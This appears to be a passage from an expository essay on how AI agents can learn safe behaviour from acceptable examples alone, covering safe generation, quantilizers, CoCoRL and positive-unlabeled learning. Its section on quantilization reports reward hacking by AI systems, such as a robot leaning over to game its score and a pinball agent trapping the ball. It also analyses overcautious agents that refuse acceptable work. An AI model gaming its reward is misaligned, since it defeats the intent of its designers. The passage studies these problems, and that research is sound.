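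Let the list for that studio be "everything", "everything except file 1", "everything except file 2" and so on. Once the learner has gone far enough down the list, the only critical rules are "everything" and "everything except the lowest-numbered file not yet shown". The learner therefore skips the lowest unseen file and proposes the next one. If file 5 is protected, files 1 to 4 eventually all appear as examples. From then on, file 5 is the lowest unseen file, so the learner always skips it. If no file is protected, file 5 eventually appears as an example, and the learner skips some other file for a while, which does no harm. The learner thus ends up leaving file 5 alone if it is protected, without ever establishing that it is, but may have proposed deleting it before then.

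Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a stronger result for finite lists of rules. After a number of distinct examples that is fixed in advance, the learner can produce new acceptable acts forever. Suppose that some of the candidate rules overlap in exactly 40 acts and that no group of candidates has a larger finite overlap. After 41 distinct examples, the overlap of the surviving rules contains at least 41 acts, so it must be infinite. An agent that chooses only new acts from this overlap, and stays silent when there are none, will therefore never commit a violation, and it will never need to be silent after the 41st distinct example.

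Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, a library of computer-checked proofs about this subject, set out how such guarantees differ in strength:

| Guarantee | What the required number of examples may depend on |
|---|---|
| Generation in the limit | The true rule and the order of the examples |
| Non-uniform generation | The true rule |
| Uniform generation | Only the class of candidates |

Finite lists allow uniform generation. A studio that knows only that its agent generates in the limit can't tell when the agent will become safe, because that depends on a rule the agent hasn't been given and on examples it hasn't seen.

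### Acceptable but narrow

A learner that keeps switching to smaller rules may eventually produce only a small part of what is acceptable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth. For example, an agent could satisfy their definition by deleting temporary files forever and never touching a draft.

Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas, and separately Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, have studied whether a generator can be both valid and broad. Karbasi and colleagues report that both groups found generation with breadth harder than plain generation, and in some versions as hard as identification. More precisely, according to a table in *Flood and Harvest* (2026), breadth is possible exactly when Angluin's condition holds, and negative examples restore breadth where the condition fails. This is plausible from the definitions, since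 an agent that ends up willing to do exactly the acceptable acts has in effect identified K. In the studio with one possible protected file, the agent would have to end up willing to delete file 5 if and only if that file is unprotected.

The results are better if the learner only has to produce a good share of the acceptable acts over time. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed measuring this share by density. With all acts in a fixed order, they consider the fraction of the first n acceptable acts that the learner ever produces. The lower density is the lowest value that this fraction keeps coming arbitrarily close to as n grows. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method has a density of zero for some classes. Kleinberg and Wei later found a method that achieves a lower density of 1/2 for every countable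 class. No method can do better in general, because the learner may not output an act after it has appeared as an example, and the examples can use up the other half.

A density of 1/2 doesn't contradict the results on breadth, because the learner proposes one act at a time and never has to specify which of the remaining acts it would also permit. A high density also doesn't guarantee high coverage. An agent could produce half of all acceptable deletions, counted in some fixed order, and still refuse nearly every deletion the studio needs.

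Panigrahi and colleagues also consider classes too large to fit on a countable list. For some of these, no learner can stop making errors, but some can make them increasingly rare. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, give an example that fits the studio. Suppose batch n contains n files, at most one of them protected. An agent that proposes different files from ever larger batches will pick at most one protected file from each, so its violation rate falls toward zero. But it may still commit a violation in every new batch and so never stop.

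Learners do worse on other uncountable classes. For every rate β above zero and up to 100%, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a class on which the lowest long-run error rate a learner can achieve is β. They also construct a class in which, for any learner, some true rule and some order of examples make every output wrong.

### How many violations come first?

Even for a countable class, a learner that generates in the limit can make mistakes for an arbitrarily long time before it succeeds. Li, Raman and Tewari show this with a class in which each rule permits everything except some finite set. For example, suppose the studio protects a finite number of files, but the agent doesn't know how many. This class is countable, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method eventually succeeds. But we can run any deterministic learner for 1,000 steps, always showing it an example it hasn't proposed, and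 afterward let the protected files be exactly the ones it proposed. Every proposal was then a violation, even though all the examples were acceptable. The same construction works for any finite number of steps. It doesn't contradict the guarantee, which only covers what happens after some unknown point.

Sometimes no program can take a description of the rules and calculate a number of examples that is sure to be enough. Anastasopoulos and colleagues report that Marcelo Arenas and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can happen even with simple classes of formal languages.

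*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) counts a learner's errors instead of asking when the last one comes. A learner that makes few errors may still make its last one very late. Suppose two candidate rules have exactly a million acts in common. The learner can propose shared acts as long as any are left, but if the examples use them all up, it has to guess which rule is true. Its only violation may then come after a million steps without one, and that long clean record would not have shown that it knew the rule.

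For a finite class, a learner using the weight-doubling method from the previous section still commits at most log₂|H| violations. It also makes its last error as early as any learner can guarantee.

For an infinite list, Kleinberg and colleagues give rule i a starting weight of 1/i² and let the learner consider twice as many rules at each step. If the true rule is at position i, the learner commits at most 3 log₂ i + log₂(π²/6) violations, which means at most 30 for the thousandth rule and 60 for the millionth. The bound depends heavily on the order of the list, so designers benefit from putting the most plausible rules first.

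With an infinite list, though, a learner can't always both make few errors and stop making them early. Li and Zhang worked out the exact trade-off for one family of rules. In the studio, rule i permits deleting every file in folders 1 to i, which are finite, and in archive i, which is endless and belongs to rule i alone. Suppose the examples have covered exactly the first k folders. The agent can propose a file from archive k, which is acceptable only if rule k is true, or one from folder k + 1, which is acceptable if any later rule is true.

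If the folders contain 10, 100, 1,000 files and so on, the two simplest policies compare like this:

| True rule | Always choose the archive | Always choose the next folder |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 3 | Up to 2 violations, none after 111 examples | Up to 1 violation, none after 1,111 examples |
| Rule 6 | Up to 5 violations, none after 111,111 examples | Up to 1 violation, none after 1,111,111 examples |

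The agent can also mix the two choices, and Li and Zhang prove that the best possible guarantees are exactly those that come from some sequence of such choices. A studio that can restore deleted files might prefer a few early violations so that people can rely on the agent sooner, while a studio that can't would prefer a single late one. Neither choice gives one-sided error. An agent that refuses to guess at these points avoids the violations, but in this family it would have to stay silent each time the examples exactly fill another set of folders.

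### When some harmful acts are shown

Anastasopoulos and colleagues study a learner that sees some harmful examples, but not a label for every act. Some acts are useful and some are harmful, and the two sets may overlap. The permitted acts are those that are useful and not harmful. The learner sees a stream of examples marked "useful" or "harmful", and every member of each set eventually appears. If there are infinitely many permitted acts, the learner must output only new permitted acts from some point on. If there are finitely many or none, it must eventually stop outputting acts.

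They conclude that this task, which they call safe generation, is at least as hard as identification and therefore impossible in general. This is surprising because plain generation is always possible for countable lists and the learner now has more information.

The duty to fall silent causes some of the difficulty. Suppose the agent knows that every deletion is useful. The files that are harmful to delete are either all the even-numbered ones and the first n odd-numbered ones, for some unknown n, or all files. The stream of examples marks even-numbered files as harmful, and the first few odd-numbered ones. If no more odd-numbered files are harmful, endless permitted deletions remain, so the agent must eventually propose one. When it does, the stream marks the next odd-numbered file as harmful, and the agent faces the same choice again. If this continues forever, all files are harmful, and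 the agent has proposed deletions infinitely often when it should have fallen silent.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues' most detailed impossibility proof has the same structure. In it, the learner has an oracle that determines whether a given pair of candidate sets would leave any useful acts. Throughout the stream, permitted acts appear to exist, but the full stream corresponds to a case with none, and the learner fails because it kept making proposals.

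They also define a relaxed version in which the learner may output anything if only finitely many acts are permitted. This resolves the problem with the odd-numbered files, because the agent can always propose deleting an odd-numbered file with a higher number than any it has been shown. These proposals are eventually right whenever infinitely many deletions are permitted.

If the useful acts are known, the relaxed version is solvable for any countable list of harmful sets, provided the learner can tell which sets leave infinitely many useful acts outside them. The learner goes through those sets in order and avoids everything in the first one that contains all the harmful examples seen so far. If a set leaves out some harmful act, an example will eventually rule it out. Over-broad guesses cause the trouble in learning what is permitted, but here they only make the agent avoid too much, so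 they are safe even if no example ever rules them out.

But the silence rule isn't the whole explanation. The relaxed version can still be impossible when the useful acts are unknown too. Suppose the disk has endless numbered series of recordings, edits and drafts. For each n, one possibility is:

- The useful deletions are all recordings, all edits and the first n drafts.
- The harmful deletions are all recordings and the first n edits.

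In one further possibility, deleting any draft is useful and deleting any recording or edit is harmful. The stream starts with n = 1. Once it has shown the first draft, the only new permitted acts are deleting edits after the first, so the agent must eventually propose one. The stream then moves on to n = 2 by showing the second draft as useful and the second edit as harmful, and so on. If this never stops, the further possibility is the true one, and every edit the agent proposed deleting was a violation, although it could have proposed deleting drafts all along. Each of these possibilities permits infinitely many acts, so the agent was never required to stay silent.

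Safe generation is therefore impossible in general, with or without the silence rule. However, the proof Anastasopoulos and colleagues give that it is "at least as hard as identification" has a gap. They use a safe generator to work out which candidate rules lie inside which others, and then name the smallest rule that fits the examples. But knowing how the candidates are nested doesn't make identification possible. In Gold's class the nesting is obvious, and the learner still fails because a new and smaller candidate fits the examples at every step. The proof assumes that all such candidates are eliminated by some point, but there can be infinitely many of them, in which case that point may never come. The proof therefore doesn't establish that safe generation is at least as hard as identification for each class, and the case with known useful acts shows that the relaxed version can be easier.

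Anastasopoulos and colleagues also identify a case in which safe generation works. If every candidate useful set has infinitely many acts outside every candidate harmful set, the learner can take a narrow guess about what is useful and remove everything in a broad guess about what is harmful. The remaining acts are permitted, and some always remain. They note that the task is also tractable if only finitely many useful acts are harmful. Those harmful acts all eventually appear in the stream, and from then on a learner that outputs only new acts will avoid them. They advise defining harm narrowly, because a very broad class of possible harms may leave no act that is certain to be permitted.

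These results differ from those of Karbasi and colleagues, for whom negative examples solved the problem for every countable class, because the labels differ in what they cover and whether they are final. Karbasi and colleagues' stream labels every possible act, and each label settles whether that act is acceptable. Every wrong candidate, even one that is too permissive, therefore conflicts with some label, so a learner can identify K by naming the first rule on the list that fits. In the stream of Anastasopoulos and colleagues, acts that are neither useful nor harmful never appear. An act marked "useful" may also be marked "harmful" later, so even the positive examples aren't reliably acceptable. A studio that wants the stronger guarantee has to make its approvals final and eventually judge every kind of deletion, including those that no technician would think of trying.

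## How much capability does caution cost?

An agent that permits only actions in the closure commits no violations if its assumptions hold, but someone else has to do the acceptable work it refuses. For box rules, the share of acceptable work it refuses is easy to calculate.

Suppose the acceptable acts form a box over d features, and the examples are independent draws spread evenly over that box. For one feature, such as speed, the m observed values cut the acceptable range into m + 1 gaps, which by symmetry have the same average length. The closure leaves out only the two outer gaps, so it misses 2/(m + 1) of the range on average, as with the parcel loads earlier, and covers (m − 1)/(m + 1). The closure contains an act only if every feature of the act is in range. If the features vary independently, the averages multiply:

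expected coverage = ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^d.

| Features | Coverage with 100 examples | Examples needed for 95% coverage on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 39 |
| 10 | 82% | 390 |
| 100 | 14% | 3,900 |

Coverage falls this fast because the agent refuses an act if even one feature is unfamiliar. With 100 examples and 100 features, an acceptable act is out of range on an average of about two features. With 1,000 features, the agent would permit about two acceptable acts in a billion. The last column is more encouraging, since the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of features.

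The formula holds for any continuous distribution of speeds, so the draws don't have to be even. Independence between features matters much more. If all 100 features rose and fell together, they would behave like one feature, and coverage would be 98% instead of 14%. The acts encountered in use must also come from the same distribution as the examples.

Designers can raise coverage without collecting more examples by leaving features out. A hospital robot that ignores a parcel's color doesn't have to see every color before it can work. But designers have to keep every feature that matters for safety, such as the toxin content of a burrito.

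### Coverage and value

Coverage doesn't account for how much an act is worth. Suppose that 99 of 100 deliveries are routine and save the hospital $10 each, and one is an urgent delivery of blood worth $10,000. The urgent trip has to go faster than any trip in the examples. A robot that refuses only this trip has 99% coverage, but it provides $990 of a possible $10,990, or 9% of the value. If the blood were worth $1 million, the robot would provide 0.1%. So unless coverage is 100%, it doesn't limit how much of the value could be lost. The example is fairly realistic, because emergencies are rare and tend to require unusual acts.

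Low coverage can also be harmless. A robot that permits 14% of acceptable trips loses nothing if the best trip for each parcel is among them. A better measure of the capability lost to caution is policy regret, a term David Lindner and colleagues use in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. It is the value of the best behavior that is actually permitted minus the value of the best behavior the learner permits.

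### A cautious driver

Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, describes each way of driving by a few averages, such as how often the car speeds and how often it gets too close to another car. The safety rules are unknown limits on weighted sums of these averages. Suppose one safe driver speeds 10% of the time and is too close 2% of the time, while another speeds 2% of the time and is too close 14% of the time. A car that drives like each of them half the time speeds 6% of the time and is too close 8% of the time. If both drivers stay within such a limit, so does the mixture. CoCoRL therefore permits every mixture of the demonstrated behaviors (the set called their convex hull) and searches for the best one for a new task.

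Safety here means keeping unwanted behavior within set limits. In the driving tests, the true rules allowed speeding in up to 20% of steps and collisions in up to 5%, so a policy can satisfy all of them and still crash. This is a much weaker standard than never deleting a finished edit.

Good demonstrators make the method far less wasteful. If the value of a behavior is also a weighted sum of the averages, some corner of the safe region is always among the best behaviors. A demonstrator who does the best that the rules allow shows the learner a corner. The learner loses nothing on any task for which it has seen the best corner, and it may lose little if it has seen a nearby corner that is almost as good. If every corner is equally likely to be the best one for a new task, about three demonstrations per corner give a 95% chance that the learner has seen the right one. A region with six corners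 needs 17 demonstrations, a box over 10 features has 1,024 corners and needs about 3,100, and a box over 20 features needs about 3.1 million. If the designers know that the region is a box, about 780 random examples give 95% coverage over 20 features, so assuming only that the region is convex can greatly increase the number of examples needed.

Lindner and colleagues also give a version for demonstrators who are only roughly optimal, but its proof treats a probability density as if it were a probability. An imperfect driver will almost never hit a corner exactly, so a small loss usually remains, although it shrinks with more demonstrations.

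The researchers first tested CoCoRL in simulated 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells with a limit on how often the agent could visit them, repeating each test with 100 random seeds. CoCoRL's solutions were consistently safe, and their value approached that of the best safe solution as the number of demonstrations grew. For comparison, the researchers tried versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what the demonstrators were trying to maximize and then maximizes it, but none of them learned safe behavior.

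Suppose the rules allow each of two actions at most half the time. The only safe behavior is then to use each action exactly half the time. A learner that infers goals concludes that the two actions are equally valuable, since the demonstrator uses both. It may then use the first action all the time, which breaks the rules.

The second test was a simulated four-way intersection, run with five random seeds. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, its search for a policy sometimes failed, and the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward. Whenever the search found a policy inside the learned region, that policy was in fact safe. A baseline that perfectly imitated the demonstrators did better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks, but unlike CoCoRL, it became unsafe when the other cars drove more aggressively than in training.

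In the most interesting result for capability, CoCoRL drove straight ahead after learning only from cars turning left and right. A learner that avoids violations can thus do something nobody has shown it. However, the designers had described each drive to the constraint learner by only four features: speeding, closeness to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. If they had included direction, every demonstration would have had zero for "went straight", and the convex hull would have excluded going straight. Much of the new ability in this test therefore came from the designers' judgment that direction has nothing to do with safety. Lindner and colleagues say that the method also works with all nine features but needs more, and more varied, demonstrations.

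In a simpler test with only one state, having more features again required more demonstrations, but the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference.

More recent methods handle the tradeoff between caution and capability in different ways. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses where each new demonstration should start and end so that the shortest safe path between the two points runs along the edge of a forbidden region. One such demonstration can reveal more about the boundary than many through open space. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains a policy to visit the same states and take the same actions as the expert, about equally often, without inferring the constraints. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026)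 explicitly balances conservatism against high-reward behavior that may include unsafe steps, so it gains capability but no longer errs only on the side of caution.

### Limiting how unusual an act may be

In 2015, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a limit that doesn't need a class of candidate rules. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a system studies burritos that people have made and learns their natural distribution, b. It then makes burritos according to another distribution, f. Taylor measures danger as the largest factor by which any burrito is more likely under f than under b. If that factor is 2^k, f has k "bits of unnaturalness".

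Let c(y) be the harm done by burrito y, which can be any amount that is not negative. Since f(y) ≤ 2^k b(y) for every y,

expected harm under f = Σ f(y)c(y) ≤ 2^k Σ b(y)c(y) = 2^k × expected harm under b.

The designers don't need to know c, so the limit covers poisons that nobody has thought of. For k = 3, the factor is 8, so if one ordinary burrito in 10,000 makes somebody ill, at most 8 in 10,000 of the system's burritos will do so on average. The system can reach that limit if the bad burritos share a trait that it makes eight times as common.

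If the natural distribution contained no violations, the limit would be 8 × 0, and the system would never commit one. But the system has to estimate b, and the idealized learning method in Taylor's post never gives any burrito a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the system uses a food printer and draws from b, restricted to burritos that the machine can print. If all of those contain something dangerous, the system is certain to print a dangerous burrito, however low its probability under b. A large k is a sign of this risk. If the machine can print only one natural burrito in a million, k is about 20. Taylor thought that even this would probably be acceptable, because a burrito that turns up once in a million is unlikely to be dangerous.

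The allowance grows quickly when the system acts repeatedly. With 3 bits per act, a particular pair of acts can become 64 times as likely as it would naturally be, and a particular sequence of ten acts about a billion times as likely. Suppose the studio keeps two copies of a finished edit on separate disks, and ordinary mistakes have a 1% chance of deleting each copy on a given night. They then destroy both copies about once in 10,000 nights. An agent with 3 bits per disk can raise the chance of deleting each copy to 8%, so it can lose the edit on about 64 nights in 10,000.

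If harms add up from one act to the next, the total expected harm stays within eight times the natural total, and the larger factors don't matter. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend a related method to sequences of decisions, and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy efficiently. Without such an assumption, the designers would have to divide the bits among the acts. If 3 bits are split evenly among 1,000 acts, each act can become only 0.2% more likely, so the system can do little except imitate. In Taylor's example of a combined harm, a long series of burritos could together carry a dangerous message, even if each one is nearly natural.

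Taylor also worried that caution could paralyze the system. Any new cooking method produces burritos that the old methods were unlikely to produce, so the system may have to make burritos almost exactly like the natural ones, even though many unusual burritos would be harmless. Here too, caution becomes more restrictive as the number of features grows. Suppose a new oven affects 100 independent details of a burrito and makes a particular version of each detail 10% more likely. A burrito with all 100 of those versions is then nearly 14,000 times as likely as before, an increase of almost 14 bits, though it may be good to eat. Taylor saw no clear solution, because somebody would have to decide which departures from the natural distribution are safe.

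More examples don't always help either. They never shrink the closure, but more varied examples can spread the natural probability over more burritos, making each one less likely and its limit stricter. Taylor suggested raising the allowance as the training set grows. A commenter on the post noted that the most cautious burrito would be an exact copy of one of the samples, but that making it would require nanotechnology, a far less cautious method than ordinary cooking.

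### Sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution

Taylor's next proposal, the quantilizer, ranks the acts in a trusted distribution, such as the acts a person might take, by how good they appear, and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes no act more than 1/q times likelier than before, so q = 1/8 corresponds to an allowance of 3 bits. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution when q is 10%, and at most 100 times when q is 1%, and no other strategy does better within the same limit on cost.

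If the apparent value of ordinary acts follows a bell curve, we can calculate how much capability each level of caution allows. In this table, one unit of value is one standard deviation, and ordinary acts do an average of 0.01 units of harm that the ranking misses.

| Acts sampled | Average apparent gain | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
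| Top 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 0.1% less than doubles the apparent gain but raises the possible hidden harm a hundredfold. In this example, a moderately cautious system has a better guarantee than either a person or a much less cautious system. The best fraction depends on the amount of hidden harm, which the designers have to estimate.

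*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a language model with three possible outputs. The first two each have a probability of 49% and are acceptable 90% and 60% of the time. The third has a probability of 2% and is acceptable 40% of the time, but a flaw in the scoring ranks it highest. A maximizer always gives the third output, so 40% of its answers are acceptable, compared with 74% for the original model. A quantilizer that samples from the top half gives the third output 4% of the time and the first output otherwise, so 88% of its answers are acceptable. If it samples from the top tenth, the figure drops to 80%, and at the top 2% it behaves like the maximizer.

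Developers can approximate a quantilizer without computing quantiles by drawing N acts from the trusted distribution and taking the best, as a comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests. An act must be drawn to be chosen, so its probability rises at most N-fold. With the bell curve above, the best of ten draws has an average gain of 1.54, compared with 1.75 for the top 10%, and both methods raise expected harm at most tenfold.

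This technique, known as best-of-N sampling, is commonly used with language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that it can fail when the scores poorly approximate what people want, and proposes scoring answers pessimistically. Developers also commonly penalize a model during training for moving away from its original behavior. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining such limits with more reliable scores, because limiting optimization doesn't fix an unreliable score.

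*When to use quantilization* shows that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on what the ranking might have missed. If acts can be much worse than they look but not much better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either choosing the top-ranked act or imitating people. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer may discard the acts with large hidden gains.

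Taylor had raised a version of this problem, using burritos as the example. Making one burrito might change history for better or worse, with large expected harms and benefits that cancel out. A single bit of unnaturalness would be enough to discard the half of cases with good consequences. The expected harm would only double, as the guarantee allows, but there would be no benefits left to offset it.

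*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. A system trained to maximize the score leaned over and fell. In the others, a car had to get out of a valley, and a pinball player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations, between 380 and 3,835 per task.

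The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. But they did substantially better than a system that imitated all the demonstrations only on the hopping robot task, and only when they learned from the top 1%. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, yet quantilizing worked best for the hopping robot. The experiments covered three small games with five seeds per method, so they are modest evidence that quantilizing prevents the worst results of a flawed score, and weak evidence that it adds much capability beyond imitation. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one participant still described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

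### Acts that nobody has shown

Taylor's limit also restricts how unusual an act can be if the system is to do it reliably. To be certain of doing something that people do with probability p, a system has to make it 1/p times as likely. Suppose ordinary acts cause serious harm once in 10,000 times, and the designers want a guarantee that the system's chance of causing such harm is at most 1%. The system can then make an act at most 100 times as likely, so it can reliably do only what people choose at least one time in 100. If people would make a particular breakthrough with a probability of one in a billion, the system can raise that to at most one in ten million.

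Limiting an AI to actions like those in its examples seems to defeat the purpose if the AI is meant to do new things. Arbital describes a conservative planner that gives people existing drugs instead of inventing new ones, and another that can fly but moves a box along the ground because the people in its examples walked. Yudkowsky writes that the aim "isn't to cripple the AI's abilities" but to stop drastic steps from happening automatically, and suggests that the AI could flag such steps for human review. *When to use quantilization* notes that projects based on imitating human reasoning could basically produce only a faster thinker, not a better one. Speed alone can be very valuable, but it doesn't help with problems that people couldn't solve in any amount of time.

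On a more optimistic view, the capability lost to caution shrinks as examples become more numerous and varied. The box formula and the driving experiments support this. A cautious learner can also go beyond all of its teachers, as the delivery robot did at the untried corner of its box. If ten specialists each show it the acceptable limit of a different feature, and the box assumption is correct, it can safely combine all ten limits in one act, even if none of the specialists could.

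The two views mostly apply to different kinds of work. For delivery robots and cars, engineers can often choose features that place useful new acts between acts people have already accepted, so collecting more demonstrations should steadily reduce the loss of capability. For new drugs, engineers would need a description of molecules that places safe new drugs, but not dangerous ones, between safe old ones. Without such a description, more examples of existing drugs would do little to make a cautious system more inventive.

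## What can stand in for examples of violations?

The film studio's disk agent has seen fifty acceptable deletions, and none of them was of a draft. The closure learner doesn't use this absence, but an agent could if it had an estimate of how often people would delete drafts when free to do so. If that estimate is about one deletion in ten, the probability of seeing no drafts in fifty deletions is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, when deleting drafts is allowed, and 100% when it is a violation. The absence of drafts is therefore about 194 times as likely if deleting them is a violation.

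An act's absence from the examples is evidence that it is forbidden only if the act would probably have appeared had it been acceptable. People would hardly ever put ricin in a burrito even if the rules allowed it, so a thousand burritos without ricin are almost no evidence that ricin is forbidden. To learn from absences, an AI has to know something about how its examples were produced, and it may permit a violation if it is wrong about that.

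### Random examples favor narrow rules

Suppose the technician picks files at random from all those that people may delete, and finished edits make up 20% of the files on the disk. Middle permits deleting the other 80%, so each of those files is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely to come up under Middle as under Everything. Each deletion of something other than a finished edit therefore multiplies the odds in favor of Middle by 1.25. The table shows the probability of Middle for an agent that starts out 90% sure of Everything, perhaps because that is the simplest rule:

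| Acceptable deletions seen | If edits are 20% of files | If edits are 0.1% of files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 51% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 91% | 10.2% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 10.4% |

The examples still never rule out Everything, but they can make it very improbable. When finished edits are rare, their absence is unsurprising, so the agent needs about 4,500 examples instead of 20 to become 91% sure of Middle.

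An agent that just follows whichever rule is more likely has no one-sided guarantee. Even for the more common edits, it would be willing to delete one until it had seen ten examples. An agent that also weighs the stakes does better, since it would refuse from the start if losing a finished edit is more than nine times as bad as a correct deletion is good.

The same arithmetic shows how to weigh a rule's simplicity against its narrowness, which Yudkowsky's number example left open. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100 and the learner has seen only the acceptable examples 3, 5, 13 and 19. There are 50 odd numbers but only seven primes from 3 to 19, so the examples favor those primes over the odd numbers by a factor of (50/7)^4, or about 2,600. They favor a rule that allows only the four listed numbers over the primes by a factor of (7/4)^4, or about 9. The learner therefore prefers the primes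 if it considered the list at least ten times less likely beforehand. If 20 draws had produced only those four numbers, the factor favoring the list over the primes would be about 73,000, and the list would probably win.

Muggleton, in *Learning from Positive Data*, worked out how well such a learner does in general. Let p(h) be the prior probability of rule h, and let g(h) be the share of all acts, acceptable or not, that h permits. After m examples that all fit h, its probability is proportional to

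p(h)/g(h)^m.

The learner relies mostly on its prior at first, then penalizes broad rules more heavily as examples accumulate. Muggleton assumes that no rule permits more than half of what occurs. Under this assumption, the learner's expected total error after m examples, with false permissions and false prohibitions combined, is at most (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m. For a similar learner that also sees labeled violations, the bound is (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m. After 1,000 examples, the bounds are 1.6% and 1.5%, so the labels add very little by this measure.

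This doesn't contradict the worst-case results on half-planes and similar classes. Muggleton's bound is an average over true rules that come up as often as the learner's prior predicts. The learner also knows how often every kind of act occurs, including violations.

Muggleton tested the idea with the program Progol on three tasks: classifying animals, recognizing illegal chess positions and recognizing grammatical sentences. With positive examples alone, the program needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy on animals and sentences than it did with a mix of positive and negative examples, but it needed more on chess. Accuracy on the animal task sometimes fell as the data grew, which Muggleton traced to large swings in false permissions. With more data the method allows longer rules, which aren't always narrower.

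The preference for small rules can also cause false permissions when the examples aren't random. Suppose the disk holds 65% temporary files, 5% logs and 30% drafts, and the agent is considering only two rules, "temporary files and logs" and "temporary files and drafts". The first rule covers 70% of the disk and the second covers 95%, so each deleted temporary file multiplies the odds in favor of the first rule by 95/70. After 20 such deletions, an initially undecided agent is 99.8% sure that it may delete logs. If the technician was just emptying the temporary folder that day, the 20 examples are no evidence for either rule, and the agent may be about to delete logs that the studio needs.

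### Unlabeled acts as a comparison

The Bayesian agent had to know that finished edits make up 20% of the disk. It could learn this by listing the disk's contents, without anyone deciding which files are safe to delete. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, argued that learning from positive data needs some extra information of this kind. Denis defined a model in which the learner gets both positive examples and unlabeled examples drawn from everything that occurs.

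One of the classes Denis proved learnable in this way consists of rules that permit an act if it meets at least one of several conditions, each with a limited number of parts. With single-part conditions, that is the class which needed hundreds of thousands of positive examples in the earlier comparison of rules. A comparison of shares shows why unlabeled data help so much:

| Condition | Share of the disk | Share of approved deletions | Ratio |
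|---|---|---|---|
| Has a backup | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Is temporary | 35% | 70% | 2 |
| Is over a year old | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |

Suppose half the files on the disk are safe to delete and the approved deletions are a random sample of them. If every file that meets a condition is safe, the condition is exactly twice as common among approved deletions as on the disk. If some of those files are unsafe, the ratio is lower. In this example, the rule is that a file is safe to delete if it has a backup or is temporary, and age alone does not make it safe. The learner doesn't need to know beforehand that half the files are safe, because it can infer this from the highest ratio.

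According to Lee and colleagues, Denis showed that every class learnable from ordinary labeled data, including half-planes, is also learnable from positive and unlabeled data. If the robot has a log of attempted trips from all around the circle and the accepted ones lie on one arc, it can look for a straight line that separates that arc from the rest.

Denis's model requires the unlabeled acts to come from the distribution that the learner will face, which is often unrealistic. Lee and colleagues give the example of genes that cause disease, where the confirmed cases come from specialized studies and the unlabeled ones from a list of all known genes. They therefore allow an imperfect reference pool. Let D* be the distribution of acts that the learner will meet and D the distribution of the pool. Their smoothness condition is that for every set of acts S,

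D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) × D(S)^(1/q),

for known constants σ between 0 and 1 and q of at least 1. With σ = 1/2 and q = 1, an event that makes up 1% of the pool can make up at most 2% of what the learner meets. With q = 2 the limit is 20%. The pool may contain any amount of irrelevant material, but it can't leave out anything that will come up. For q = 1, this is mathematically the same as Taylor's limit on unnaturalness, with σ = 1/8 corresponding to 3 bits. Taylor imposes the limit on the system's own acts, while Lee and colleagues assume it about the world.

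An imperfect pool defeats the usual method, which is to treat all unlabeled acts as violations and choose the rule with the fewest errors. Suppose the studio permits deleting either temporary files and drafts or temporary files and finished edits, and the truth is the former. Drafts make up 10% of approved deletions. The pool is 60% temporary files, 30% drafts and 10% finished edits. If approved deletions and pool files count equally, the errors are:

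| Rule | Approved deletions refused | Pool files permitted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files and drafts | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Temporary files and finished edits | 10% | 70% | 80% |

The method picks the wrong rule because drafts are so common in the pool. If the files encountered in use are 72% temporary, 8% drafts and 20% finished edits, which the smoothness condition allows with σ = 1/2, one request in five is a false permission. If the pool had matched those proportions, the sums would have been 80% and 102%, and the method would have picked the right rule.

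Lee and colleagues build on a rule of thumb from applied work, which they call Pessimistic-ERM. ERM stands for empirical risk minimization, the usual practice of minimizing errors on the data. The pessimistic version considers only rules that permit at least a share 1 − ρ of the positive examples, where ρ is a small tolerance, and chooses the one that permits the fewest acts in the pool. In the studio, this excludes the rule with finished edits because that rule refuses 10% of approved deletions.

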